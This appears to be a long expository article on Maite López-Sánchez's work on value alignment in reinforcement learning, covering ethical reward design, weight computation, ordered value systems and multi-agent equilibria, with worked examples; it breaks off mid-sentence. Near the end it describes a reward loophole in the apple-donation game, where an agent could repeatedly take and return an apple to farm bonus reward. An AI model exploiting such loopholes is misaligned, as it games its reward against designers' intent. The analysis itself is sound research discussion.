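# Maite López-Sánchez on designing ethical environments for value-aligned reinforcement learning

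## Who is Maite López-Sánchez, and what does she mean by value alignment?

Maite López-Sánchez is a computer scientist who works on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots ("agents") share an environment and affect one another. Much of her recent research concerns value alignment, the problem of making sure that such agents act in line with human values. With colleagues in Barcelona, she has developed a method that adjusts the rewards an agent learns from, so that the behaviour that earns the most reward is also ethical. They have proved that the method works under stated conditions.

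According to her university page, Maite López-Sánchez is a full professor (*catedrática*) at the Universitat de Barcelona and belongs to two research groups, WAI, on visualisation and artificial intelligence, and CLiC, on language and computation. She received her doctorate in September 1999 from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), where Ramon López de Màntaras supervised her thesis on teams of robots that map unknown places. She was research manager at the software company iSOCO until 2003, and from 2006 to 2024 she coordinated her university's part in a master's degree in artificial intelligence. She has continued to work with Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar of the IIIA, who co-wrote most of the alignment papers in *Scientific Publications*, the university's list of her work. Marc Serramia and Manel Rodriguez-Soto are first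 authors of many of them. She and Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised Rodriguez-Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), which brings together four papers on the method. She now co-leads a CSIC project on "Learning ethics to guide AI decisions" that runs until December 2028.

She has also taken part in public discussion of AI and its dangers. She attended a United Nations expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2017, later published a chapter on AI autonomy in military technologies, and gave a radio interview about value alignment in May 2026. With 18 co-authors, she wrote *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the first conclusions of a discussion day at a 2017 conference. Its central question was whether people can, and should, build ethically aware agents, and her technical papers address the first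 part of that question, whether they can.

### How an agent learns from rewards

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) sets out the group's idea of alignment most fully. López-Sánchez is the third of its four authors. The paper's running example is the public civility game, a simulation in which an agent has to walk from home to work. A piece of garbage blocks the path, and a second agent is walking nearby.

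The state of this small world consists of the positions of the two agents and the garbage. In each state the learner picks an action, such as moving ahead, throwing the garbage aside or carrying it to a bin. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that specifies which action the learner takes in each state, and learning means searching for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

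The agent's individual objective, the task it was built for, is to arrive quickly, and the reward $R_0$ expresses it: 20 at the destination and −1 for each step before that. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent maximises a discounted return,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 (the paper's experiment uses 0.7). Three steps at −1 followed by the 20 give −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. Five steps followed by the 20 give only 0.59. Those are the returns that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report for an agent that throws the garbage out of its way regardless of who is there, and for one that takes it to the bin. So an agent that learns from $R_0$ alone will throw, and will sometimes hit the other agent.

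To do better, a designer can attach a second reward to each action. The result is a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which each action earns several separate rewards, here $R_0$ and an ethical reward $R_v$. Every policy now has two returns. One policy may be better on speed and another on civility, so "the best policy" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to rank or weigh the two returns.

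### Values, preferences and habits

The content of the ethical reward depends on how one defines a value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value as a standard for what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. For example, they count inequity as bad, and civility and beneficence as good. They insist that a moral value is more than a preference over actions, and they then use "ethical" and "value-aligned" as synonyms. This makes alignment demanding, because an agent that faithfully does what its owner prefers is not aligned if the owner prefers something wrong.

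The same stance makes them distrust imitation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward people seem to be pursuing from their observed behaviour, and an agent can then pursue that reward too. They argue that this aligns the agent with human habits, which may not be ethical. The learned knowledge also contains no explicit statement of the norms at stake. They take an example from Thomas Arnold and colleagues, who made a similar objection in 2017: a robot sent out to buy something should never decide to steal it. A robot that learned by watching shoppers would find that people nearly always pay, but not that they are obliged to.

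This is a good argument against relying on observation alone, but it does not establish that norms written by a designer are better, since designers have habits and blind spots too. To deal with this, López-Sánchez and her co-authors follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating an ethical challenge (deciding which moral theory, or mixture of theories, to encode in machines) from a technical one (how to encode it so that ethical behaviour is guaranteed). They say they will work on the technical challenge.

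In practice the distinction is harder to maintain. The paper presents its definition of a moral value as a response to the ethical challenge, and the definition settles some contested matters. For instance, it rules out values whose norms contradict each other, and so sets genuine moral dilemmas aside. The paper justifies this with an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a person would.

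### Duties and good deeds

Ethicists long classified actions as obligatory, forbidden or merely permitted. In the mid-twentieth century, J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm drew attention to actions that fit none of these categories well because they are good to do but not required. Philosophers call these actions supererogatory, and charity is a standard example. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude from such cases that a list of duties cannot capture a moral value by itself. They define each value by a normative part, which specifies what an agent must and must not do, and an evaluative part, which specifies how praiseworthy or blameworthy an action is.

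Formally, a moral value $v$ is a pair $\langle N_v, E_v \rangle$. $N_v$ is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges one action. The function $E_v$ scores an action from −1 (it strongly demotes the value) to 1 (it strongly promotes it). A prohibited action must score below zero, and an obligatory action must score zero or higher. In the civility game, the only norm in $N_v$ prohibits throwing the garbage so that it hits the other agent. That action scores −1, and taking the garbage to the bin scores 1. Throwing the garbage aside where it harms nobody doesn't break the norm.

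On this account, an agent behaves ethically if it complies with every norm and also acts in the most praiseworthy way available. An agent that sets the garbage harmlessly to one side has done nothing forbidden, but it fails the second condition because it could have used the bin. López-Sánchez and her co-authors bring in supererogation to make room for good acts that nobody has to do, but their definition then requires the machine to do them. They acknowledge in a footnote that the definition may seem too restrictive, and defend it as an assumption their guarantees depend on, much as game theorists assume that players always maximise their utility. That seems reasonable for proving theorems. As an account of ethics, it sets a stricter standard for robots than most people set for each other, which may or may not be desirable.

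### From a value to a reward

The first step of the method, reward specification, turns the pair into numbers. Each norm yields a penalty of −1 whenever the agent performs an action that the norm prohibits, or does something else when an action that the norm obliges is available. The normative reward $R_N$ is the sum of these penalties, so it is never above zero. The evaluative reward $R_E$ is the action's score if the score is positive, and 0 otherwise. The ethical reward is their sum:

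$$R_v = R_N + R_E$$

These formulas leave out parts of the definition. The agent receives no penalty for a blameworthy action that no norm prohibits, because the authors did not want to restrict it further. Every norm violation carries the same penalty, however grave it is. Although the paper stresses that context matters to moral judgement, the formulas use the state only to determine which actions are available. The designer has to include the rest of the context in the description of the action, as with "throwing the garbage and hitting someone". The designer's workload stays modest, though, because only the norms and the praiseworthy actions have to be specified.

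Although the method eventually adds the two parts together, it distinguishes them because a single total can hide an offence. An agent that hits someone once (−1) and bins two pieces of garbage (+2) finishes on +1, ahead of an agent that harmed nobody and cleaned up nothing. An ethical policy is therefore defined as one whose normative return $V_N$ is exactly zero and whose evaluative return $V_E$ is as high as any policy can make it.

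The authors then prove that an agent can safely maximise the sum, provided that at least one ethical policy exists. $V_N$ cannot exceed zero, and $V_E$ cannot exceed its maximum, $M$. An ethical policy reaches both limits, so its total is $M$, the highest possible. Any other policy that totals $M$ must also reach both limits, because neither part can exceed its limit to make up for a shortfall in the other. Every policy that maximises $R_v$ is therefore ethical, and in that sense the translation from values to rewards is sound.

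The proviso is stronger than "ought implies can", the maxim the paper uses to explain it. Being able to keep the norms is not enough, because a single policy must keep them all and also earn the highest possible praise. If the agent could reach those two pieces of garbage only by hitting someone, it could still keep the norm by leaving them where they are, but no policy would be ethical in the paper's sense, and an agent that maximised the sum would hit the person. The proof also takes the value as given. It shows that the rewards express the norms and scores the designer wrote down, whatever they are.

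### Why change the environment and not the agent?

The agent still has its own task, and the reward for that task, $R_0$, can conflict with the ethical reward, $R_v$. The Barcelona group addresses this by changing the environment and leaving the learner as it is, whereas most work in the field would keep the environment and look for a cleverer learner. In ethical embedding, the second step of the method, the designer multiplies $R_v$ by a large enough number and adds it to $R_0$. In the resulting environment, the agent has a single reward, and its best policy is also an ethical one. The designer can calculate how large the number has to be because the method keeps $R_0$ and $R_v$ separate until this step.

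The main reason for working this way is that the designer may not control the learner. Rodríguez Soto points out that improving a learner requires access to it, and that other parties may bring agents whose preferences and algorithms the designer cannot change. An agent that receives a separate ethical reward may also give it little priority. Merging the rewards into one removes that choice and keeps learning simple enough for the most basic algorithms. The thesis traces the idea to mechanism design, the branch of economics that arranges incentives so that self-interested parties produce a good collective result, and to research on social dilemmas, where a "structural solution" changes the rules by adding sanctions or rewards. Similarly, fines can discourage littering whatever residents think about litter.

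How widely this argument applies depends on who sets the rewards. A city can enforce its fines, but in reinforcement learning whoever trains the agent usually computes the reward, so an outside developer could leave out the ethical part. The argument is strongest where the designer runs the environment in which the agents learn, or can impose penalties that matter to the agents' owners. The agent must also learn well enough to find the best policy, so the designer always has to give some thought to the algorithm.

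Letting the agent receive the separate rewards and handle them itself also has advantages. The thesis calls this multi-objective model the natural way to get an agent to consider both objectives. When one company builds, trains and deploys the agent, third parties are no longer a concern, and the remaining reason to merge the rewards is mostly convenience. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can follow a strict order (norms first, task second) without anyone finding the right multiplier. Its developers can see whether a low score came from slowness or a broken norm. If it has learned a range of policies, it can switch between them when priorities change, whereas an agent with a merged reward would have to be retrained. Rodríguez Soto replies that nothing guarantees a multi-objective learner will put ethics first. That is true of agents in general, but less so of one whose developer has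 fixed the order in advance. The environment approach seems better for open systems with many owners, but its advantage is debatable elsewhere.

### Between machine ethics and AI safety

This work draws on both machine ethics and AI safety. Machine ethics is the study of how to give artificial agents moral principles. Its researchers distinguish top-down approaches, in which designers specify the principles, from bottom-up ones, in which the agent learns them. AI safety focuses more on preventing harm from systems whose objectives differ from what people intended. In the Barcelona method, designers specify the norms and the agent learns how to follow them. As in AI safety, some limits are treated as a minimum for any agent that acts among people, but the method also includes praiseworthy acts, which safety researchers would usually leave out.

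Safety researchers commonly use the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent pursues its task within fixed limits. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that this framework cannot rank ethics above the task. The difference is probably smaller than they suggest, since a designer could first calculate the highest attainable evaluative return and then set it as a limit.

The contrast with language models is larger, because in 2026 the companies that train them rely heavily on learned rewards. They ask people to compare answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements, or they have an AI system grade answers against written principles. For mathematics and code, they can often check the answer automatically. The objection about habits has less force here than against pure imitation, because raters judge behaviour instead of displaying it, and written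 principles state norms explicitly. But a learned reward is an estimate, so nobody can prove from it that an agent never gains by breaking a norm. With $R_N$ and $R_E$, anyone can also see which norm produced which penalty.

That clarity depends on an environment small enough to describe completely. Someone has to list the actions and recognise a violation in every state, which is easy for garbage and a bin but much harder for an open-ended conversation, where whether a sentence is disrespectful is a matter of judgement. Rodríguez Soto restricts the thesis to tabular learning, in which the agent keeps a separate entry for every combination of state and action, because tabular algorithms have been proven to find the best policy and deep neural networks have not. A language model has too many possible prompts and replies to list in such a table.

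## How can rewards be set so that one agent learns to behave ethically?

Ethical embedding merges the task reward $R_0$ with the ethical rewards $R_N$ and $R_E$. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar do this with a single number, the ethical weight $w$:

$$R = R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$$

Other researchers had already added weighted ethical rewards to an agent's task rewards, but the three authors knew of no earlier proof that the agent would then learn to behave ethically. They cite a 2018 warning by Peter Vamplew and colleagues that what the agent learns depends heavily on the relative scale of the rewards being added. For example, if theft carries a penalty of 10 but the stolen goods bring a reward of 20, the agent still gains by stealing.

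The designer aims to find a weight for which every policy that maximises $R$ is ethical-optimal, meaning that it is ethical and earns the most task reward of any ethical policy. Every maximising policy must be ethical-optimal because several may tie for the highest return, and the designer can't control which one the agent learns.

### Why a large enough weight exists

The theorem requires only that at least one ethical policy exists. Some finite $w$ will then always work. The published proof is a sketch, which is easy to write out in symbols.

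Take an ethical-optimal policy $\pi$. Its normative and evaluative returns add up to $M$, the highest possible total. Any unethical policy $\rho$ falls short of $M$ by some amount $d$ greater than zero. It may earn more task reward than $\pi$, but it can match or beat $\pi$ on the merged reward only if

$$V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{\pi} \geq w\,d$$

Any weight above $(V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{\pi})/d$, the task reward the agent gains for each unit of ethical reward it gives up, therefore rules $\rho$ out. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies (ten states with three actions each give 59,049), so these ratios have a maximum. With a weight above that maximum, no unethical policy can be optimal. Some policy must be optimal, so an ethical one is. All ethical policies have the same ethical total $M$, so the optimal ones are those with the most task reward.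 This also holds when policies can choose actions at random, because a random mixture of deterministic policies can be optimal only if every policy in the mixture is.

The argument requires a finite environment. Suppose an agent could choose any amount of harm $x$ between 0 and 1, receiving a task reward of $\sqrt{x}$ and a penalty of $wx$. For large $w$, its best choice is $x = 1/(4w^2)$, which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

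A weighted sum is enough here, even though weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on speed and civility. Someone might reasonably prefer the balanced one, but no weighting selects it. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4, while one of the extremes scores at least 5. The policies that some weighting does select make up the convex hull, and (4, 4) is not among them. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) explain in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* why this isn't a problem for ethical policies. An ethical policy has the highest possible ethical total, so it would be selected if the task had no weight, which puts it on the hull. In a finite environment, the designer can then give the task a small positive weight, or equivalently give ethics a large one, without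 any unethical policy being selected.

### Computing the weight

The theorem doesn't give the size of the weight. Comparing $\pi$ with every other policy would be infeasible in all but the smallest environments, so the authors' algorithm compares it only with policies that could be optimal.

The algorithm starts by computing part of the convex hull. Value iteration, a standard way to solve a known environment, finds the best return from each state by repeatedly combining the immediate reward with the best returns from the states that may follow. Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008, does this with sets of return vectors and discards any vector that no weighting would select. The Barcelona algorithm considers only weights of the form $(1, w, w)$, which leaves fewer policies to track. From these it picks the ones with the highest normative and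 evaluative returns, which are the ethical-optimal policies. It then looks for a $w$ at which they have a higher weighted return than the rest of the hull from every state. For $n$ policies and $|S|$ states, this requires solving $n \cdot |S|$ inequalities with $w$ as the only unknown.

Computing the convex hull accounts for nearly all the computing time and takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration.

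### The civility game worked through

The 2021 paper applies the algorithm to a version of the public civility game in which only one agent learns and the other follows a fixed routine. Taking the garbage to the bin earns an evaluative reward of 10, and throwing it at the other agent costs 10. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
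| Throws the garbage and hits the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Keeps the norm but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the reward of 10 for using the bin is worth only 2.4 at the start because it arrives four steps later (10 × 0.7⁴).

The thresholds are the weights at which neighbouring policies have equal merged returns. The agent is indifferent between hitting someone and merely keeping the norm when 4.67 − 10$w$ = 2.27, so $w$ = 0.24. It is indifferent between keeping the norm and using the bin when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4$w$, so $w$ = 0.7. A designer who compared only the worst policy with the best would solve 4.67 − 10$w$ = 0.59 + 2.4$w$ and get a weight of about 0.33. At that weight the agent would harm nobody, but it would leave the garbage lying around.

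The authors suggest 0.71 as a weight that solves the game. The ethical policy then returns 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.294, and the policy that ignores the bin returns 2.27, a difference of about 0.02, or 1% of the return. The authors report that an agent using Q-learning, a basic tabular algorithm, learned to use the bin. But an agent whose estimates are off by a few hundredths could easily settle on the second-best policy. That mistake would be fairly harmless in this game, since the policy that hits someone returns only −2.43, but in another environment the second-best policy could be the harmful one.

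A larger weight fixes this, and the theorem always allows one. At $w$ = 1 the lead is 0.72, and at $w$ = 2 it is 3.12. The group prefers small weights because it assumes that incentives cost the designer something, as real payments would. In a simulation they are free, so it seems better to leave a margin. The margin shouldn't be enormous, though, because a huge $w$ makes differences in task reward relatively tiny, and the agent may then be slow to learn the quickest route.

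### Several values in order

People usually hold more than one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), on which López-Sánchez is the sixth of eight authors, extends the method to a value system, a set of values ranked by priority. A 2023 workshop version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, sets out the approach. Each value gets its own reward, and the agent's task is included as the value of "achievement", which may not come first. The agent does as well as possible on the top value and uses lower values only to break ties.

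The workshop paper illustrates this with four actions scored on three values, where the third value has priority, followed by the first and then the second. The scores are (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). Two actions tie at 8 on the third value, and (4, 3, 8) wins because it scores higher on the first value, which comes next in priority. Weights of (10, 1, 100) select the same action, with 843 points against 808 for the runner-up. The much smaller weights (3, 1, 4) also select it. Equal weights would too, so the example is an easy one.

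The authors prove by induction, adding one value at a time, that suitable weights exist for any order in a finite environment. Finding these weights is harder than before because there are now several unknowns. The authors use linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The program fixes the weight on achievement at 1, requires the ethical policy's merged return to exceed that of every other policy on the hull by a small margin, and makes the ethical policy's return as low as those constraints allow.

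Their main example is a car on a small grid. It earns 14 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that, 10 for driving over a bumpy area and 10 for hitting a pedestrian. The pedestrians choose their crossings at random. The hull contains 14 policies. When safety is ranked first, comfort second and achievement last, the best policy scores 6 on achievement and 0 on both comfort and safety. A car that pursues only its task scores 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety.

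The program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety is the top value but can have the smallest weight, because the weights are incentives and do not measure how much each value matters. The ethical policy scores zero on both comfort and safety, so its merged return is 6 whatever their weights are, and the program does not favour one sufficient pair of weights over another.

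Swapping safety and comfort would change nothing on this map, because one policy fully satisfies both. Moving achievement above comfort should change the car's behaviour, since it could then cross bumpy ground to save time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report in the 2026 article that the car's behaviour varies with the order of these values.

The algorithm's running time grows quickly as values are added. The workshop paper reports tests on artificial grids with one dimension for each value. On grids seven cells wide, the average time rose from 6 seconds with four values to 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and 4.8 hours with seven. Each added value multiplied the number of states by 7 but the time by about 8, 14 and then 25. Almost every setting with more than seven values took over ten hours. But if a society changes its order of priorities, the designer can reuse the hull and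 repeat only the remaining steps, which took milliseconds.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, assess the method using philosophical work on the structure of norms and reasons. They praise it for giving moral considerations separate rewards, since an action can then be good in one respect and bad in another. But they object that it ranks values in the same order in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases the promise might matter more than the other person's welfare. They also think that achievement belongs to self-interest, not morality. If achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes learn to behave immorally.

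The workshop paper partly answers the point about achievement with the principle that the end doesn't justify the means, and a designer can put achievement last. The objection to a fixed order is harder to answer. Under a strict order, the smallest difference in a higher value overrides everything below it. If every trip carried some risk to pedestrians and a parked car carried none, a car that put safety first would never leave. The weights would also become extreme. Suppose driving were worth 6 points more than staying parked and carried a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a 10-point penalty. For the car to stay parked, the safety weight would have to exceed 600,000, and the car would have to learn from collisions it almost never experienced.

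### What the guarantee depends on

When duty and praise conflict, as in the earlier case of garbage that an agent can reach only by hitting someone, no ethical policy exists and the single-value theorem fails. Suppose an agent can either wait, which earns returns of (1, 0, 0) on $R_0$, $R_N$ and $R_E$, or push past someone to help a third person, which earns (0, −1, 3). The merged return is 1 for waiting and 2$w$ for pushing, so the agent will push at any weight above 0.5. Raising the weight, the remedy in all other cases, makes the violation more attractive here. The extension to ordered values can solve this if the designer enters the norm and the good deed as two separate values and ranks the norm higher, because a best policy then always exists. They must be separate because each value in the workshop version has a single reward for both good and bad actions, so praise can still make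 up for harm within a value.

Discounting makes the definition of an ethical policy strict about timing, because a good deed adds less to the evaluative return the later it is done. In the civility game, an agent that reaches the bin one step later than necessary earns an evaluative return of 1.68 instead of 2.4, and therefore counts as unethical. An agent following the best policy will give up any amount of task reward to do a good deed sooner, even when nobody benefits from its being done sooner.

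Dargasz (2025) independently tested the method in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Dargasz adapted the group's code to a world in which a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. The robot may push people off the bridge, and it can rescue people who have fallen into the water. The world had too many states to list by hand, so Dargasz estimated the set by sampling random positions and actions.

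The required weight was 0.53 for the usual starting state alone and 3.56 for all states. The higher figure came from a state in which the robot is about to complete its delivery and has to turn back for a rescue. Dargasz then trained a neural network with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the minimum computed for all states. In 1,000 test runs, the robot always delivered the package, pushed nobody and carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in. This is a good result, especially since the theorem's guarantee does not cover neural networks.

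After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent trained on the old map made rescues in only 61 of 791 runs. With a new weight and retraining, it succeeded every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers one environment at a time. The reason-based agent that Dargasz proposes as an alternative also failed on the new map until one of its networks was retrained. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, calculating the weight exceeded a two-hour limit. This slowness is a weakness of the algorithm and is consistent with the group's own timings.

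Dargasz also argues that the method is fundamentally limited to deterministic environments, in which each action leads to only one next state. This seems wrong about the theorem, since the 2021 paper defines returns as expected values and the workshop paper computes weights for a car among pedestrians who move at random. The limit more likely lies in the adapted code, which was written for the civility game. But Dargasz is right that the formal guarantee is lost when someone has to estimate the probabilities from samples. A weight computed from an estimated model is certain to work only in that model, and a weight just above the minimum leaves little room for error.

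Even an exact model can describe the wrong problem. In one of Dargasz's tests, each training run ended when the agent made its delivery, so delivering first would have made a later rescue impossible. The agent therefore walked around the delivery point to avoid stepping on it. A robot that works all day could still perform a rescue after delivering, so it has no reason to behave like this.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) raise a different objection in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They call the 2021 paper the closest to their own work, but criticise its linear weighting because an agent with a good average may still concentrate its violations in a few terrible episodes, and good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They trained agents in the survival game Craftax, where killing harmless animals is an easy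 way to get food. Among agents with similar average scores, one trained on a weighted sum killed more than one animal in 13.8% of episodes, while one trained to stay within a limit of one killing per episode exceeded it in 0.4%.

This shows that linear weighting handles budgets badly, but the Barcelona theorem is about a different case. The normative reward is never above zero, so its average can be exactly zero only if there are no bad episodes for good ones to offset. The weight in the comparison was also too low to deter the agent, which lost 1 point for each killing but gained about 2.5. At the strictest settings, every method Singh and colleagues tried brought violations close to zero. Their objection does apply when no policy can avoid violations altogether, because under the 2021 definition the policy with the best average is then acceptable, however unevenly the harm is spread.

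## Does the method still work when several agents learn at once?

The single-agent theorem assumes everything around the learner behaves in a fixed way. In the 2021 civility game, for instance, the second pedestrian follows a set routine. If that pedestrian is learning too, each pedestrian's best policy depends on what the other does, and both keep changing. López-Sánchez and her co-authors worked on this harder problem in 2020, before they had the single-agent theorem, and returned to it in 2023 and 2025.

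They model the situation as a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents. In each state, every agent picks an action, and the next state and each agent's reward can depend on all the actions. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would get it more reward, given the other agents' policies. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium when every agent's policy is a best response to the others.

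A dominant policy is one that is best for its agent whatever the others do. A driver's best response is to keep to whichever side of the road everyone else uses. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are therefore both Nash equilibria, but neither keeping left nor keeping right is a dominant policy. An agent that has a dominant policy can learn it without predicting what the others will do.

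### Two agents and one piece of garbage

In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (2020), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar began with social dilemmas, in which everyone ends up worse off if each agent acts only in its own interest. They argued that existing models of these dilemmas left out ethics. Norms can rule out an action whatever its outcome, and people sometimes pursue what their society values even when it isn't best for them. They therefore defined a sequential moral dilemma as a Markov game in which all the agents could behave ethically, but at least one Nash equilibrium is unethical.

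Their example is the civility game with two learners. The garbage starts in a random place, and being hit by it costs an agent 3 points. Without any ethical rewards, the agents can expect these returns (the left agent's comes first):

| | Right agent ethical | Right agent unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| Left agent unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

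Each agent gains 1.08 by behaving unethically, whatever the other does, so both will. Each also lowers the other's payoff by 0.93. Because this harm is smaller than the gain, each agent ends up 0.15 better off than if both had behaved ethically. Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, then, the agents would not benefit from cooperating, so the case for ethical conduct has to rest on the value of civility, not on the agents' own welfare. The margin is small, though, and if each unethical agent lowered the other's payoff by more than 1.08, the table would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

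The structural solution adds penalties and bonuses until no unethical policy is a best response. Every finite Markov game has at least one Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium contains only best responses, so every equilibrium must then be ethical. To check whether the rewards are large enough, the designer compares the worst case for an ethical agent with the best case for an unethical one. In the table these are 4.37 and 6.38, so the ethical rewards must shift the comparison by more than 2.01. The actual temptation to act unethically is only 1.08, so this test is stricter than necessary. The method uses it because it leaves the designer with a single inequality to check for each agent.

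They conclude that every sequential moral dilemma can be solved this way, which seems too strong. If another agent might reach the garbage first, an ethical agent earns no bonus in the worst case. An agent that delays before using the bin is unethical by definition, but it can still earn most of the bonus if nobody gets there before it. Raising the bonus widens the gap between the two cases, so no size of bonus passes the test. The group's 2023 theorem covers a narrower class of games.

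In the experiment, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set both the penalty for hitting someone and the bonus for using the bin to 10. They ran each of three scenarios 300 times, with 3,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes per run. Both agents used ordinary Q-learning.

| Rewards | Average steps to destination | Episodes in which an agent was hurt | Episodes ending with garbage in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
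| Task only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Task and norm | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Task, norm and bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

A walk with nothing in the way takes 3 steps. Ethical agents took 11% longer than unregulated ones, and nearly all of that delay came from the norm, since the bonus added only 0.03 steps. Agents that only followed the norm left the garbage at the side of the street as often as in the bin, presumably because the two were equally convenient. The experiment shows that two simple learners can find the ethical equilibrium, but it is an easy test of whether they will do a good deed that slows them down.

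### Making ethical conduct dominant

A Nash equilibrium gives an agent a reason to behave ethically only as long as the others keep to their policies. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues aimed for dominance instead. They call a policy best-ethically-dominant if it is ethical-optimal whatever the other agents do. If every agent has such a policy, these policies form a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. They prove that whenever a finite game has such an equilibrium, some finite ethical weight makes it a dominant equilibrium under the merged reward. The proof resembles the single-agent one.

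The existence of that equilibrium is a strong assumption. If two agents stand in the middle of a street with a piece of litter at each end, each should go for the piece the other leaves. There are two good ways to divide the work, but neither agent has a policy that is best whatever the other does. Many moral situations are like this, because what one person ought to do often depends on what others are already doing. The authors also note that testing whether a Markov game has a dominant equilibrium is still an open problem, so a designer may not be able to tell whether the theorem applies.

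Where it does apply, dominance makes the computation much easier, because the designer can split the game into one problem per agent:

1. Fix the other agents' policies arbitrarily. In the experiment, they simply stood still. Then find the agent's best ethical policy, ranking ethical reward above individual reward. Because that policy is dominant, the arbitrary choice doesn't affect the answer.
2. Fix the other agents at the ethical policies found in this way, and use the single-agent algorithm to compute the weight that this agent needs.
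3. Take the largest of the agents' weights and use it for everyone.

The group could have given each agent its own weight, but thought it unfair to pay some agents more than others for behaving ethically.

The second step also requires that if ethical conduct is a best response when everyone else is ethical, it is the best policy whatever the others do. The authors have in mind cases where a few agents can do all the good that is needed, as when a child falls into a shallow pond and one rescuer is enough. They reason that an agent needs the largest incentive when the others are already behaving well, so a weight that works then will always work. Without this condition, a suitable weight still exists, but the procedure may not find it.

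### Apples and a donation box

The 2023 experiment adapts the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples that grow back slowly. Two agents share a grid of 12 cells, three of which grow apples. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and when both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. The experiment adds a box where agents can donate or take apples.

The value to be learned is beneficence, or acting for the benefit of others. An agent loses 1 point for every step it has fewer than 10 apples, gains 1 for each apple it gathers and loses 1 for each apple it donates. The norm forbids an agent from taking apples from the box when it already has enough, with a penalty of 1. Donating a surplus apple while the box has room earns an evaluative reward of 0.7.

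A donation costs 1 point and earns 0.7$w$, so it cannot pay for itself immediately at any weight below 1.43. For a box that holds five apples, the algorithm returned 1.6 for the more efficient agent and 2.6 for the other, and the authors used 2.6 for both. Boxes for one and 15 apples needed weights of 2.2 and 1.9. After 60,000 training episodes, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 400 steps in each environment, with these average holdings at the end:

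| Environment | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Box | Both survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

The total harvest hardly changed (between 41.5 and 44 apples), so the agents survived by sharing rather than by gathering more. Inequality between them, measured by the Gini ratio, fell from 0.6 without ethical rewards to 0.08 with the largest box. But the largest box left both agents with fewer apples than the smallest one did, and it didn't save any agent that would otherwise have died. About 15 apples sat in it unused. The agents kept donating because they receive the evaluative reward for donations whether or not anyone needs the apples.

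The game also has a loophole that the authors appear to have missed. An agent with plenty of apples can take one out of the box and put it back. Taking it breaks the norm, but returning it earns a bonus, so an agent that did this forever would have a higher evaluative return than any agent that kept the norm. On the strict definition, the game therefore has no ethical policy, and the theorem does not apply to it.

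The trained agents behaved well anyway because the penalty of 1 outweighs the bonus of 0.7, which makes every round trip a loss. The authors state that a bonus of 2.34 would have encouraged the same conduct. With their discount factor of 0.8, however, a round trip would then be worth

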